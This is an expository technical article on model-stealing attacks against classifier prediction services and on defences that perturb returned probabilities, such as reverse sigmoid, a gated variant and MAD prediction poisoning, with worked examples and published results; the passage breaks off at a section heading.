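# Perturbing a Classifier's Returned Probabilities to Prevent Model Stealing

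## How a classifier is copied from its returned probabilities

Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its answers, without access to its internals. The target is usually a prediction service, where a company trains a classifier, keeps the weights and training data private, and charges customers for each input. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) names Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the providers. The service often returns a probability for every class rather than only naming the most likely one, because customers want to know how confident the model is. These probabilities are also good training data for a copy.

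Some defences alter the probabilities before the service returns them. The altered probabilities should still be useful to an ordinary customer, but a copy trained on many of them should perform worse. How well this can work depends on what the copy learns from the probabilities.

The attacker collects a set of inputs, sends them to the service and stores each one with the probability vector it returns. The attacker then trains a model on these pairs, using the probability vectors in place of human labels and so avoiding paying for labelling. The classifier behind the service is the protected model, and the attacker's copy is the clone. A good clone has high accuracy on the protected model's task or high agreement with the protected model, meaning that the two give the same top label (the class with the highest probability) on a large share of test inputs.

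The attacker in *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) does not know the protected model's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. The standard form of the attack does assume that every legitimate query returns a complete probability vector, as *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) states. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses Knockoff Nets as one of its two extraction attacks, alongside plain training on the returned probabilities.

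### What the probabilities add to a label

A neural classifier with K classes first computes K unbounded numbers, the scores or logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

yₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Every entry of the result is positive, and the entries sum to one. The set of all vectors with K non-negative entries that sum to one is called the probability simplex. For three classes, it is a triangle whose corners are the vectors that put all the probability on one class.

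To train the clone, the attacker needs a measure of how far its output f lies from the returned vector y. The standard choice is the cross-entropy:

L(y, f) = −Σₖ yₖ log fₖ

For a fixed y, L is smallest when f equals y. The 2018 preprint of *Knockoff Nets* notes that minimizing L is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The training algorithm computes the gradient of L with respect to the clone's weights and takes a small step in the opposite direction. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2020) writes that step as Gᵀy, where row k of the matrix G is the gradient of log fₖ with respect to the clone's weights. So the step is a sum of K directions, one for each class, weighted by the returned probabilities. Changing y changes how much each direction contributes but not the directions,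 which depend on the clone and the input.

A small example shows what the lower entries contribute. Suppose a classifier with the classes dog, wolf and truck returns (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) for a photograph of a husky. Early in its training, the clone gives (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) for the same photograph. With softmax and cross-entropy, the loss falls fastest when the clone's three scores move in the direction y − f, the returned vector minus the clone's output.

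- Trained on the probabilities, the clone's scores get a push of (+0.30, −0.02, −0.28). Dog goes up, truck goes down, and wolf stays almost where it is.
- Trained on the label alone, which amounts to the vector (1, 0, 0), they get (+0.60, −0.30, −0.30). Wolf and truck go down by the same amount.

The probabilities for a single photograph show that huskies resemble wolves, which the label does not. A clone can learn this resemblance from labels alone, but only with many photographs near the border between the dog and wolf classes, where the label flips. The probabilities also give the exact gap between the wolf and truck scores inside the protected model, log(0.28/0.02) ≈ 2.6, while the label shows only that dog scored highest. For a model as simple as logistic regression, such equations can be enough to solve for the parameters. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using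 Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that Tramèr and colleagues did this in 2016.

Training on returned probabilities can also produce a more accurate model than training on the original labels. When Orekondy and colleagues queried a classifier of 256 everyday object categories with its own training images, the clone reached 82.6% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for the protected model. They attributed this to the regularizing effect of soft targets. On their three other classifiers, the clone reached only 0.92 to 0.99 times the original's accuracy.

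### Where the queries come from

An attacker who had the protected model's training images would hardly need the model, so in practice the inputs have to come from somewhere else. Some inputs are unsuitable. When Lee and colleagues queried a digit classifier with uniformly random inputs, it assigned most of them to one class, and the clone learned to predict that class for everything.

Knockoff Nets queries the protected model with natural images from some other collection. Orekondy and colleagues trained four protected models, one each for everyday objects, 200 species of bird, indoor scenes and grades of diabetic eye disease. They queried each with 60,000 images drawn at random from ImageNet, a general collection of 1.2 million photographs. The clones reached between 0.82 and 0.96 times the accuracy of the originals. The bird classifier's clone reached 68.0% accuracy, against 76.5% for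 the original, even though only about 1% of the bird classes have a counterpart among ImageNet's categories. Unrelated photographs evidently reveal enough of the protected model's behaviour to train a clone, as long as they are numerous and varied. Swapping ImageNet for OpenImages, a collection gathered from Flickr, changed the results by at most 0.04 times the original accuracy.

They also trained a reinforcement-learning policy to choose which categories of image to sample. It was rewarded for images on which the protected model was confident, for variety among the predicted classes, and for images on which the clone still disagreed with the protected model. This saved many queries when the pool of images included the protected model's own training data. The gain was mostly small with an unrelated pool, so the later defence experiments in *Prediction Poisoning* used random sampling. A similar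 attack on a commercial image-analysis service produced what they judged a reasonable copy for about $30.

The second source of queries is synthetic. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, start from a handful of seed images and grow the set in rounds, a procedure they call Jacobian-based dataset augmentation:

1. Send the current set of images to the protected model and record the labels.
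2. Train the clone on them.
3. For each image x, compute how the clone's output for the recorded label changes as each pixel changes. This is one row of the clone's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives with respect to the input.
4. Add a new image, x + λ·sign(that row), with a small step size λ such as 0.1, and return to the first step.

The method places queries along the directions in which the output varies most. Each round doubles the set, so 100 seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds. Against a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, whose accuracy was 94.97%, the clone reached 81.20% from 150 seeds taken from a public test set, and 67.00% from 100 digits that the researchers drew with a laptop trackpad. Papernot and colleagues wanted the clone for crafting adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, rather than for its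 accuracy. For that purpose, the clone needs only to share the protected model's decision boundaries. The protected model misclassified up to 84.24% of the examples they crafted on the clone. Their attack used only labels, which were all the service returned. Later work on defences uses the same procedure to generate queries but trains on probabilities.

*Prediction Poisoning* compares the two sources using 50,000 queries each and no defence. The third column below shows results for the original Jacobian procedure, and the fourth shows results for a variant by Juuti and colleagues that computes the derivatives for several of the nearest classes. All figures are test accuracies in per cent.

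| Task of the protected model | Protected model | Clone, Jacobian | Clone, Jacobian variant | Clone, Knockoff Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 99.1 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.0 | 38.7 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 92.0 | 28.6 | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 72.2 | 5.3 | 39.2 | 51.9 |
| CUB200 (200 species of bird) | 80.4 | 6.8 | 21.5 | 65.1 |
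| Caltech256 (256 kinds of object) | 80.0 | 12.5 | 29.5 | 74.6 |

Clones trained on natural images are more accurate than those made with the original Jacobian procedure in every comparison, and by a wide margin when there are many classes. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because steps along the Jacobian tend to produce images that the protected model itself misclassifies, and the clone learns those mistakes. Jacobian queries are therefore an easier test of a defence than natural images, so the Knockoff Nets column matters more. The clones here had the same architecture as the protected model, but Orekondy and colleagues report that using other architectures made no real difference.

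In a data-free attack, the attacker trains a generator to synthesize queries instead of using natural images or seeds. The generator may, for instance, produce queries on which the protected model is very confident, or on which it and the clone disagree, according to *D-ADD* (2025). Data-free attacks need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023).

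### What the defender can change

The defender must answer each query without knowing whether a customer or an attacker sent it. Orekondy and colleagues' defence therefore treats every query alike and perturbs each answer independently, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts. They chose not to detect attackers by their queries because detection relies on strong assumptions about the query stream, for example that an attacker's successive queries lie close together. This assumption holds for Jacobian-based augmentation, which produces near-duplicates, but not for an attacker who sends unrelated photographs.

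The defender also does not know the clone's architecture, its starting weights or how the attacker trains it. The matrix G depends on all three, so a defender who wants to push the step Gᵀy in a direction that harms the clone has to guess at G, usually by computing it on a proxy model. The defender must also return a valid probability vector, which leaves little freedom to disturb a model that may have a hundred million weights. With three classes, for example, the defender can only choose a point in a triangle.

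Within that space, the defender can either keep the top label or change it. For the husky, the protected model computed clean probabilities of (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) for dog, wolf and truck. If the defender returns (0.50, 0.02, 0.48), dog still comes first, but the push on the clone's scores is now (+0.10, −0.28, +0.18), so the clone learns to associate huskies with trucks. If the defender returns (0.24, 0.74, 0.02), the top label becomes wolf. The distortion, measured as the sum of the absolute differences from the clean probabilities, is 0.92 in both cases, but a customer who reads only the top label is affected only by the second, which gives a wrong answer.

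A label-preserving defence always returns the same top label as the unperturbed classifier. Rounding the probabilities and publishing only the largest few are also label-preserving. Other defences accept some wrong labels in exchange for more room to mislead the clone, but must keep the loss of accuracy for honest users small. A label-preserving defence cannot lower the service's accuracy, but it has a drawback that follows from a short argument.

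### The label-only bound

If the perturbation never changes the top label, an attacker can discard the rest of each probability vector and train on the top labels alone, which is called a label-only attack. The resulting training set is the same one the attacker would have collected from an undefended service that returned only labels. This holds even if the attacker chooses queries based on earlier answers, as in Jacobian-based augmentation, because the same labels lead to the same next query. Training the same way on the same data produces the same clone, apart from the randomness of training.

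So a defence that preserves the top label cannot stop an attacker from copying the classifier as well as labels alone allow, however it changes the other probabilities. Lee and colleagues, whose own defence aims to keep the top label, acknowledge this limit and try to force the attacker down to it. A service could get the same protection by returning only labels. The advantage of a successful label-preserving defence is that customers still receive some information about confidence, and that advantage depends on how much of the information is true.

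The argument requires the defence to preserve the top label on every input. A defence could leave the top label unchanged on the inputs customers normally send but change it on out-of-distribution queries, which are unlike anything the protected model was trained to classify. It could then score perfectly on a standard accuracy test without being label-preserving in this sense, and the bound would not apply to it, because Knockoff Nets sends mostly out-of-distribution queries.

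It is still unclear how many more queries a label-only attack needs to produce an equally good clone. Lee and colleagues found that it needed about 4 times as many on CIFAR-10 and about 64 times as many on MNIST, so no single figure fits both. Whether the extra queries deter an attacker depends on their price and on how many inputs the attacker has. At the $1 to $10 per thousand queries that Lee and colleagues quote for image classification in 2018, 50,000 queries cost $50 to $500. Four times as many would cost $200 to $2,000, which would hardly stop a company that wanted the model. If the inputs are medical records or photographs of employees, the attacker may not have four times as many to send.

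The second is how faithful the clone becomes. Lee and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10 that a clone trained on labels can match the protected model's top labels well while its probabilities still differ noticeably. This difference hardly matters to an attacker who wants to sell a rival labelling service, but it matters more to one who needs the confidence values themselves or wants to use the clone to craft adversarial examples.

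## The reverse-sigmoid formula

Reverse sigmoid, the defence Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a fixed formula. The service computes its clean probabilities, applies the formula to each, rescales the results to sum to one, and returns them. The defence needs no proxy model, retraining or record of earlier queries. The goal is to limit the attacker to the label-only bound.

### Deriving the returned value

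The derivation starts from an attacker who has already succeeded, so that the clone's output equals the clean vector y. If the service now returns some other vector ŷ, the clone's cross-entropy loss is

L = −Σₖ ŷₖ log yₖ

This loss weights the probability returned for class k by −log yₖ, where yₖ is the clean probability. For the husky, whose clean probabilities are 0.70 for dog, 0.28 for wolf and 0.02 for truck, the weights are 0.36, 1.27 and 3.91. The loss therefore grows fastest when probability moves from the most likely class to the least likely one.

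Lee and colleagues write the returned value as

ŷₖ = α(yₖ − r(yₖ)), where r(yₖ) = β(s(zₖ) − 1/2)

Here α scales the entries so that they sum to one, and s is the sigmoid function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from minus infinity to plus infinity. The perturbation r stays between −β/2 and +β/2, so the formula changes each probability by at most β/2 before rescaling.

That leaves the choice of z. The loss is largest when z is plus infinity for the top class and minus infinity for the unlikely ones, but the size of the perturbation would then no longer depend on the probabilities at all. To keep some of their meaning, Lee and colleagues chose z = γ s⁻¹(y), where s⁻¹(y) = log(y/(1 − y)) is the inverse of the sigmoid. It is positive for probabilities above one half and negative for those below. The full formula is

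ŷₖ = α(yₖ − β(s(γ s⁻¹(yₖ)) − 1/2))

The parameter γ controls the shape of the curve. At γ = 1, s and s⁻¹ cancel, and the value before rescaling is the straight line (1 − β)y + β/2, which an attacker could easily undo. With γ below 1, the subtracted term is fairly flat in the middle and very steep close to 0 and 1. Because it rises faster than y near the ends, the returned value increases with y through the middle of the range, peaks, and then falls as y approaches 1. Likewise, as y decreases toward 0, the returned value falls to a minimum and then rises.

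### A two-class example

Take β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. With γ at one half, s(γ s⁻¹(y)) simplifies to √y/(√y + √(1 − y)).

Suppose the clean probabilities are (0.98, 0.02). For 0.98, the simplified expression gives 0.875, so the formula subtracts 0.8 × (0.875 − 0.5) = 0.30, leaving 0.68. For 0.02, it gives 0.125, so the formula adds 0.30, giving 0.32. With two classes the perturbations always cancel, so the values sum to one, α is 1, and the service returns (0.68, 0.32).

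If the clean value is instead 0.832, the simplified expression gives about 0.690, the formula subtracts 0.152, and the answer is again 0.68. The formula therefore has no unique inverse, so someone who sees 0.68 can't tell which of the two clean values produced it, even if they know β and γ exactly.

| Clean probability of the top class | Returned probability |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.67 | 0.60 |
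| 0.832 | 0.68 |
| 0.925 | 0.70 |
| 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 |

Honest customers face the same ambiguity. At these settings they never see a confidence above about 0.70, and an answer with a clean probability of 1 looks like one with a clean probability of 0.67. A customer who sends every case with a returned confidence below 0.65 to a human reviewer would send some of the most certain cases along with the doubtful ones.

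The open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox implements the formula in its *art.defences.postprocessor* module with gentler defaults of β = 1.0 and γ = 0.1, which turn (0.98, 0.02) into about (0.88, 0.12). Its documentation describes γ as specific to the dataset and model, so the defaults are only a starting point.

### More than two classes

With two classes, γ below 1 and β no larger than 1, the formula preserves the top label because it never lowers the larger probability below one half. With many classes, the top label can change. Suppose a classifier with 100 classes gives its top class a probability of 0.30 and another class 0.0001. At β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the formula changes 0.30 to about 0.383 and 0.0001 to about 0.392 before rescaling. Rescaling multiplies every entry by the same number, so the class that started at 0.0001 still ranks above the original top class. At these settings,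 this can happen whenever the original top probability is below about one third.

Lee and colleagues want the defence to leave the top label unchanged, but their final formula does not ensure this. They say only that the defence tends not to change the label when one class dominates. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, therefore classify reverse sigmoid as a defence that does not guarantee an individual answer will keep its top label.

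Rescaling also shrinks the top class's probability more when there are many classes. The formula lifts every near-zero probability to almost β/2, so many such classes make the total before rescaling large. Suppose the top class has a clean probability of 0.98 and the remaining 0.02 is spread evenly over the others. At the same β and γ, the top class gets 0.17 and each of the others gets 0.09 if there are ten classes. If there are a hundred, the top class gets 0.017 and each of the others gets 0.010.

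The returned vector is nearly flat, so the clone has little to learn from, and this probably explains much of the harm to it. At the start of training, when the clone gives all hundred classes 0.01, the clean probabilities push the top class's score up by 0.97 and the perturbed ones push it up by 0.007. The perturbed push is still in the correct direction, but it is more than a hundred times weaker, and a small error in fitting is enough to put another class on top. A high loss does not in itself ruin a clone, because training changes the clone's output to match the returned vector, and a clone that matched it exactly would still have the right top label wherever the formula had kept it.

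### What the defence did to the clone

Lee and colleagues tested the formula on six datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (also images of everyday objects) and IMDB (film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative). For the image datasets, they trained the protected model on 67% of the training data and gave the attacker unlabelled images from the other 33%. The attacker's task was therefore easier than in Knockoff Nets, because the images were of the same kind as those used to train the protected model. The smaller training set also explains why the protected models are less accurate than usual for these datasets.

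The attacker sent 19,200 queries and trained a clone on the returned probabilities, randomly shifting and flipping the images during training. The clone was a convolutional network called AllConv for the images and a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads text in both directions, for the reviews.

The table shows the clone's agreement with the clean model, first without and then with the defence. The fourth column shows how often the defended service gives the same top label as the clean model, and the last column shows the service's accuracy without and with the defence.

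| Dataset | Clone agreement, no defence | Clone agreement, defended | Service's agreement with its clean self | Service's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.43 → 0.43 |
| STL-10 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| IMDB | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.81 |

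Against this attacker, the defense greatly reduces the clone's accuracy on every dataset, and on CIFAR-100 the clone is barely better than guessing. But a drop of at least 20% was partly built into the experiment. For each dataset, Lee and colleagues searched for values of β and γ that reduced the clone's accuracy by at least 20%, then kept the setting that stayed closest to the clean probabilities. The drop is therefore less informative than how much the probabilities had to change to produce it.

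On CIFAR-10, the reverse-sigmoid defence changed the model's top label on 15% of inputs, so it does not preserve labels there. Accuracy fell by only 0.02, probably because most of the changed labels were on images that the model was unsure of and had already got wrong.

The loss in the probabilities was much larger. Lee and colleagues report a mean absolute error per class below 0.2 on most datasets. With ten classes, 0.2 is the largest error possible, because the absolute differences between two probability vectors sum to at most 2. The error of 0.17 on MNIST means a total distortion of about 1.7, and the 0.16 on Fashion-MNIST and STL-10 means about 1.6. On CIFAR-100, an error of 0.02 is also close to the maximum. The figure of 0.48 for CIFAR-10 must be a mistake or a different measure, because it is more than twice what ten classes allow. For the film reviews, which have two classes, the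 distortion was about 0.8. So on most of the datasets, customers still received the original top label but lost nearly all the other information in the probabilities.

When Lee and colleagues added independent random noise to the MNIST probabilities, the service's top label matched the clean model's on only 60% of inputs, yet the clone agreed with the clean model on 98%. Training the clone averages out noise that varies from one image to the next, but not a formula that distorts every answer in the same way. Random noise that kept the ranking of the classes came closer to reverse sigmoid on CIFAR-10. It lowered the clone's agreement to 46% without changing any top labels, while reverse sigmoid lowered it to 40% but changed 15% of them. On Fashion-MNIST, the rank-preserving noise had no effect, and the clone's agreement stayed at 95%. The argument for reverse sigmoid is therefore that it works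 more consistently across datasets.

They also report that the defence works better on more accurate classifiers, because confident answers receive a larger perturbation. They trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 and stole each one with an AllConv clone. The most accurate protected model, at 0.75, had a clone at 0.36, while the least accurate, at 0.24, had a clone at 0.21. The mechanism is plausible, but this comparison only weakly supports it. A model with 24% accuracy on ten classes is already near the 10% expected by chance, so its clone's accuracy can't fall much further. The comparison also measures only the gap between each protected model and its clone, without a clone of the unprotected model to show how much of that gap the defence caused.

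### Attackers who know the formula

Lee and colleagues also tried four adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. For comparison, an attacker who simply trained on the perturbed probabilities reached an agreement of 0.40.

The first attack applies the same formula to the clone's output, on the idea that if the clone's perturbed output matches the service's, their clean outputs may also match. The agreement was 0.10, the same as guessing among ten classes. The humps in the curve are a good explanation for this failure. At β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, clean probabilities of 0.0001 and about 0.32 give the same value before rescaling, so the clone can match an entry even when its clean probability is badly wrong. Where the curve slopes downwards, the gradient also pushes the clone's probability in the wrong direction.

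Replacing cross-entropy with squared error gave 0.18. Lee and colleagues again blame the formula's ambiguity, but slow learning from nearly flat vectors seems a likelier cause. Squared error has the same minimum as cross-entropy, a clone that outputs the returned vector, and training can reach it without inverting the formula. Lee and colleagues trained AllConv with plain stochastic gradient descent, whose steps shrink in proportion to the gradient, so an attacker might have done somewhat better by taking larger steps or training for longer.

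The third is a recovery attack. Lee and colleagues gave the attacker 16,670 pairs of clean and perturbed vectors, which a real attacker would have to obtain or imitate, and trained a small network with two hidden layers to predict the clean vector from the perturbed one. The network recovered part of the lost information, and more than a linear regression did, but it recovered less where the perturbation was larger. A clone trained on the recovered probabilities reached only 0.22.

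All three attacks did worse than ignoring the defence, which suggests that these versions were poor more than that the formula is secure. Later recovery attacks did considerably better. The argument for the formula's security is also weaker than it looks. Lee and colleagues point out that if each of K entries has two possible clean values, the attacker faces up to 2ᴷ combinations per answer, but most of these are excluded because the clean probabilities must sum to one. In the example above, the alternative to a near-zero probability is about 0.32, and no more than three classes can have a probability that high.

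The fourth, the label-only attack, reached 0.78 agreement at 19,200 queries, compared with 0.82 for an attacker who gets clean probabilities from an undefended model. An attacker who knows about the defence therefore loses only 0.04 of agreement, even though some of the returned labels are wrong.

### Four times or sixty-four

The remaining protection is the extra data that a label-only attack needs. The abstract's figure of "up to 64 times more queries" comes from an MNIST experiment that did not include the defence. Lee and colleagues fixed the attacker's budget at 50,000 queries and varied the number of real images from which the attacker could make them. Training on probabilities reached 97% agreement with 300 images, while training on labels reached 96% with 19,200, which is 64 times as many.

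The ratio therefore counts images rather than queries, and the two clones it compares are not quite equally good. MNIST is also so easy that 300 images make the clone almost as good as it can get. Near that limit, one more percentage point can require many more images, so the ratio depends heavily on the chosen threshold. The comparison on CIFAR-10 is cleaner. An attacker with clean probabilities needed 4,800 queries to reach an agreement of 0.7813, while a label-only attacker needed 19,200, or 4 times as many. For a classifier of ordinary photographs, 4 is the better guide to how much the defence can multiply the queries an attacker needs, though it is still one measurement on one dataset.

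Even that assumes the defence is strong enough to make the attacker prefer labels, which it isn't at gentler settings. *QUEEN* (2024), which proposes a different defence, tested reverse sigmoid on CIFAR-10 at β = γ = 0.2, a setting chosen to leave the service's accuracy intact. A clone trained directly on the perturbed probabilities reached 85.33% accuracy, compared with 87.42% without any defence and 83.78% from labels alone, so the attacker had no reason to discard the probabilities.

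The formula shows the same weakness at small distortion budgets. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) compared defences at distortions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Clones of a CIFAR-10 classifier had error rates of 9.0%, 9.1% and 9.3% under reverse sigmoid, and 9.0%, 8.7% and 9.3% under random noise. For a classifier of 200 bird species, at a distortion of 0.5, the clone had a higher error rate under random noise (50.7%) than under reverse sigmoid (45.9%). In the 2018 experiments, the formula outperformed noise at distortions several times larger.

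### Applying the formula only to confident answers

The formula's main practical attraction is that it costs almost nothing to compute. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* measured 0.10 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 query with or without it, while the gradient-based defence of Orekondy and colleagues took 58 milliseconds. The 2023 paper keeps this advantage and tries to reduce the distortion. Its variant, called Deception, multiplies the perturbation by a gate:

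ŷₖ = N(yₖ − β · s(1000(y_max − τ)) · (s(γ s⁻¹(yₖ)) − 1/2))

N rescales the values to sum to one, and y_max is the clean probability of the top class. The factor of 1000 makes the gate act almost like a switch. The gate is close to 1 when y_max is above the threshold τ, so the service returns the reverse-sigmoid answer, and close to 0 when y_max is below τ, so the service returns the clean probabilities. According to the paper, the design adds noise to uncertain predictions and spares confident ones, but the equation does the opposite.

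The equation's version leaves uncertain answers unchanged, and those are the ones whose top label reverse sigmoid can change. With β = 0.8, γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.8, the service returns the answer with a top probability of 0.30 unperturbed, and the top label stays the same on every input. The gate also adds ambiguity. In the two-class example, a returned 0.68 could come from a clean 0.832 or 0.98, and now also from a clean 0.68 that the service left alone. However, the customer gets a stranger confidence scale, on which a clean 0.79 is returned as 0.79 and a clean 0.98 as 0.68. The paper sets τ equal to β, so a stronger perturbation applies to fewer answers, and with β above 1 it applies to none.

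The researchers tested the variant against Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries. They allowed an average distortion of up to 0.9 and an increase of at most one percentage point in the service's error rate. The clone had the following error rates, in per cent.

| Task of the protected model | No defence | Reverse sigmoid | Gated variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18.0 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.9 | 64.2 | 70.3 |
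| House numbers | 30.9 | 51.1 | 59.7 |
| German traffic signs | 7.2 | 14.2 | 21.7 |
| Bird species | 61.1 | 83.8 | 85.6 |

The gate improves on the original formula in every row, by 2 to 9 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, though, the gated defence adds less than 4 points to the clone's error. The paper also tested two data-free attacks, which, like Knockoff Nets, trained on the returned probabilities. The gate would help an attacker who uses only the labels, because it removes the wrong labels that reverse sigmoid sometimes returned.

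## Prediction poisoning by turning the clone's gradient

Reverse sigmoid changes each probability by a fixed rule, regardless of how the clone trains. Orekondy and colleagues instead choose the probabilities that turn the clone's training step furthest from its original direction, a defence they call MAD, for maximizing angular deviation. Its main version allows some wrong top labels, because they found that attackers can often steal a model from its top labels alone.

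### The angle between two training steps

Trained on the clean probabilities y, the clone takes the step Gᵀy, where row k of G is the gradient of log fₖ with respect to the clone's weights. If the service returns ỹ instead, the step becomes Gᵀỹ, with the same G. MAD chooses ỹ to maximize

H(ỹ) = ‖ Gᵀỹ/‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy/‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

Dividing each step by its length leaves only its direction, so H equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two steps. H is 0 when the steps point the same way, 2 when they are at right angles and 4 when they are opposite. If θ is more than 90°, a small step computed from the perturbed answer makes the clone fit the clean answer worse.

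The returned vector must be a valid probability vector, and its distortion ‖y − ỹ‖₁ must not exceed the budget ε. A variant called MAD-argmax also requires the top label to stay the same. The defender sets only ε and does not need to retrain the protected model.

For the weights in the clone's last layer, θ is the angle between y − f and ỹ − f, where f is the clone's current output.

### A proxy model with random weights

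The defender cannot see the clone, so MAD computes G on a proxy model. For every query, the service runs the input through the proxy and computes the gradient of each class's log-probability. This takes one backward pass per class, which makes the defence slow when there are many classes.

Orekondy and colleagues compared proxies with accuracies of roughly chance level, 25%, 50% and 75%. An untrained proxy with random weights gave the best defence, even though the attacker is trying to build a well-trained clone. The defence uses the same random weights for every query.

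They conjecture that a proxy with a high loss gives a more useful gradient. A possible reason is that the clean step at the last layer is y − f, and as a proxy learns, f approaches y until the difference is little more than the proxy's own errors. Reversing that difference is unlikely to mislead a clone that makes different errors. An untrained proxy gives every class a roughly similar probability, as a clone does at the start of its training.

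The proxy's architecture mattered much less than its weights. A proxy built on VGG16, a standard image network, also worked against clones built on ResNet-34 and DenseNet.

### Finding the returned vector

Gradient-based search for the best ỹ often ended in poor local maxima. This is partly because H rises in every direction from the clean vector, so the outcome depends on where the search starts. Orekondy and colleagues therefore use a shortcut motivated by a 1981 theorem of Karla Hoffman: a convex function on a closed and bounded convex set reaches its maximum at one of the set's extreme points. The extreme points of the probability simplex are its K corners, so the solver tries only those:

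1. Compute y on the protected model and G on the proxy.
2. For each class k, calculate H at the corner that puts all the probability on k, and keep the corner with the highest value, y*.
3. Return ỹ = (1 − α)y + αy*, where α is ε/‖y − y*‖₁ or 1, whichever is smaller.

The published pseudocode takes the larger of the two values in the third step. That must be a misprint, because α would then never be less than 1.

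Suppose the clean vector is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the proxy gives each class one third. In the last layer, the clean step is y − f = (0.27, −0.03, −0.23). The corners for classes 1, 2 and 3 turn this step by 23°, 97° and 143°, so the solver selects class 3. Moving the clean vector a fraction α of the way to that corner changes its entries by 0.6α, 0.3α and 0.9α, for a total distortion of 1.8α.

| Budget ε | α | Returned probabilities | Angle in the last layer |
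|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0° |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | (0.53, 0.27, 0.20) | 13° |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | (0.47, 0.23, 0.30) | 40° |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) | 83° |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | (0.30, 0.15, 0.55) | 122° |
| 1.8 | 1.00 | (0, 0, 1) | 143° |

Classes 1 and 3 tie at α = 1/3, which corresponds to ε = 0.6. At larger values, the top label becomes class 3, which the protected model ranked last.

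The corner search does not always find the best answer, because H is not convex. In this example, the vector (0.30, 0.34, 0.36) also has a distortion of 0.6, but it turns the step by about 176°, compared with 83° for the solver's answer. It would not necessarily do more harm, though, because H ignores the step's length. This vector's step is only one eighth the length of the clean step, while the solver's is almost half that length. A clone averages its steps over a batch of images, so a very short step in the wrong direction has little effect.

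Orekondy and colleagues also tested whether G matters. In one version, they replaced it with the identity matrix, so that the solver maximized the angle between the probability vectors themselves. In another, they chose the corner at random. On MNIST, the random corner did poorly, the identity matrix did slightly better, and MAD beat both. With the identity matrix, the solver always chooses the least likely class. The last layer alone would give the same choice if the proxy's output were uniform, so MAD's advantage must come from the earlier layers or from unevenness in the proxy's output.

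### Which answers get a wrong label

The budget at which the top label changes depends on how confident the protected model is. If m is the gap between the clean probabilities of the top class and class k, moving toward corner k changes the label once ε exceeds

2(1 − yₖ) · m/(1 + m)

In the example, m is 0.5 and the limit is 0.6. For a clean vector of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the limit is 0.975. The limit reaches 1 only when the protected model is completely certain, so a budget slightly below 1 keeps the right label on the most confident answers but gives many uncertain ones a wrong label.

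This suits the defender, because a classifier is usually confident on the kind of input it was trained for and less confident on the unrelated photographs that Knockoff Nets sends. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes MAD as an accuracy-constrained defence, meaning that it can change individual predicted labels as long as the service's accuracy on familiar inputs stays above a chosen threshold. A larger α gives more protection but lowers accuracy.

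Customers lose much that accuracy doesn't measure. At ε = 0.95, the defense returns about (0.51, 0.005, 0.485) in place of the clean answer (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The top label is still right, but a nearly certain answer now looks almost evenly split between two classes, one of which had a probability of only 0.01 in the protected model's clean answer.

### MAD-argmax

MAD-argmax uses the same solver but searches only the part of the simplex where the original top class still has the highest or tied-highest probability. Each corner of that region splits the probability evenly over a group of classes that includes that top class. With three classes and class 1 on top, the corners are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

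For the clean vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the same uniform proxy, the best of these is (½, 0, ½), which turns the last-layer step by 83°. With a budget of 0.6, MAD-argmax returns (0.525, 0.075, 0.40), which turns the step by 68°. It reaches (½, 0, ½) at a budget of 0.8, and a larger budget does not increase the angle. MAD turns the step by 113° at a budget of 0.8 and by up to 143° with a larger budget. In this example, then, the defence cannot push the clone backwards if it keeps the label.

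The region has 2ᴷ⁻¹ corners. Ten classes give 512, which a computer can easily check one by one, but 200 bird species give far too many to check that way.

### How far the steps turned in practice

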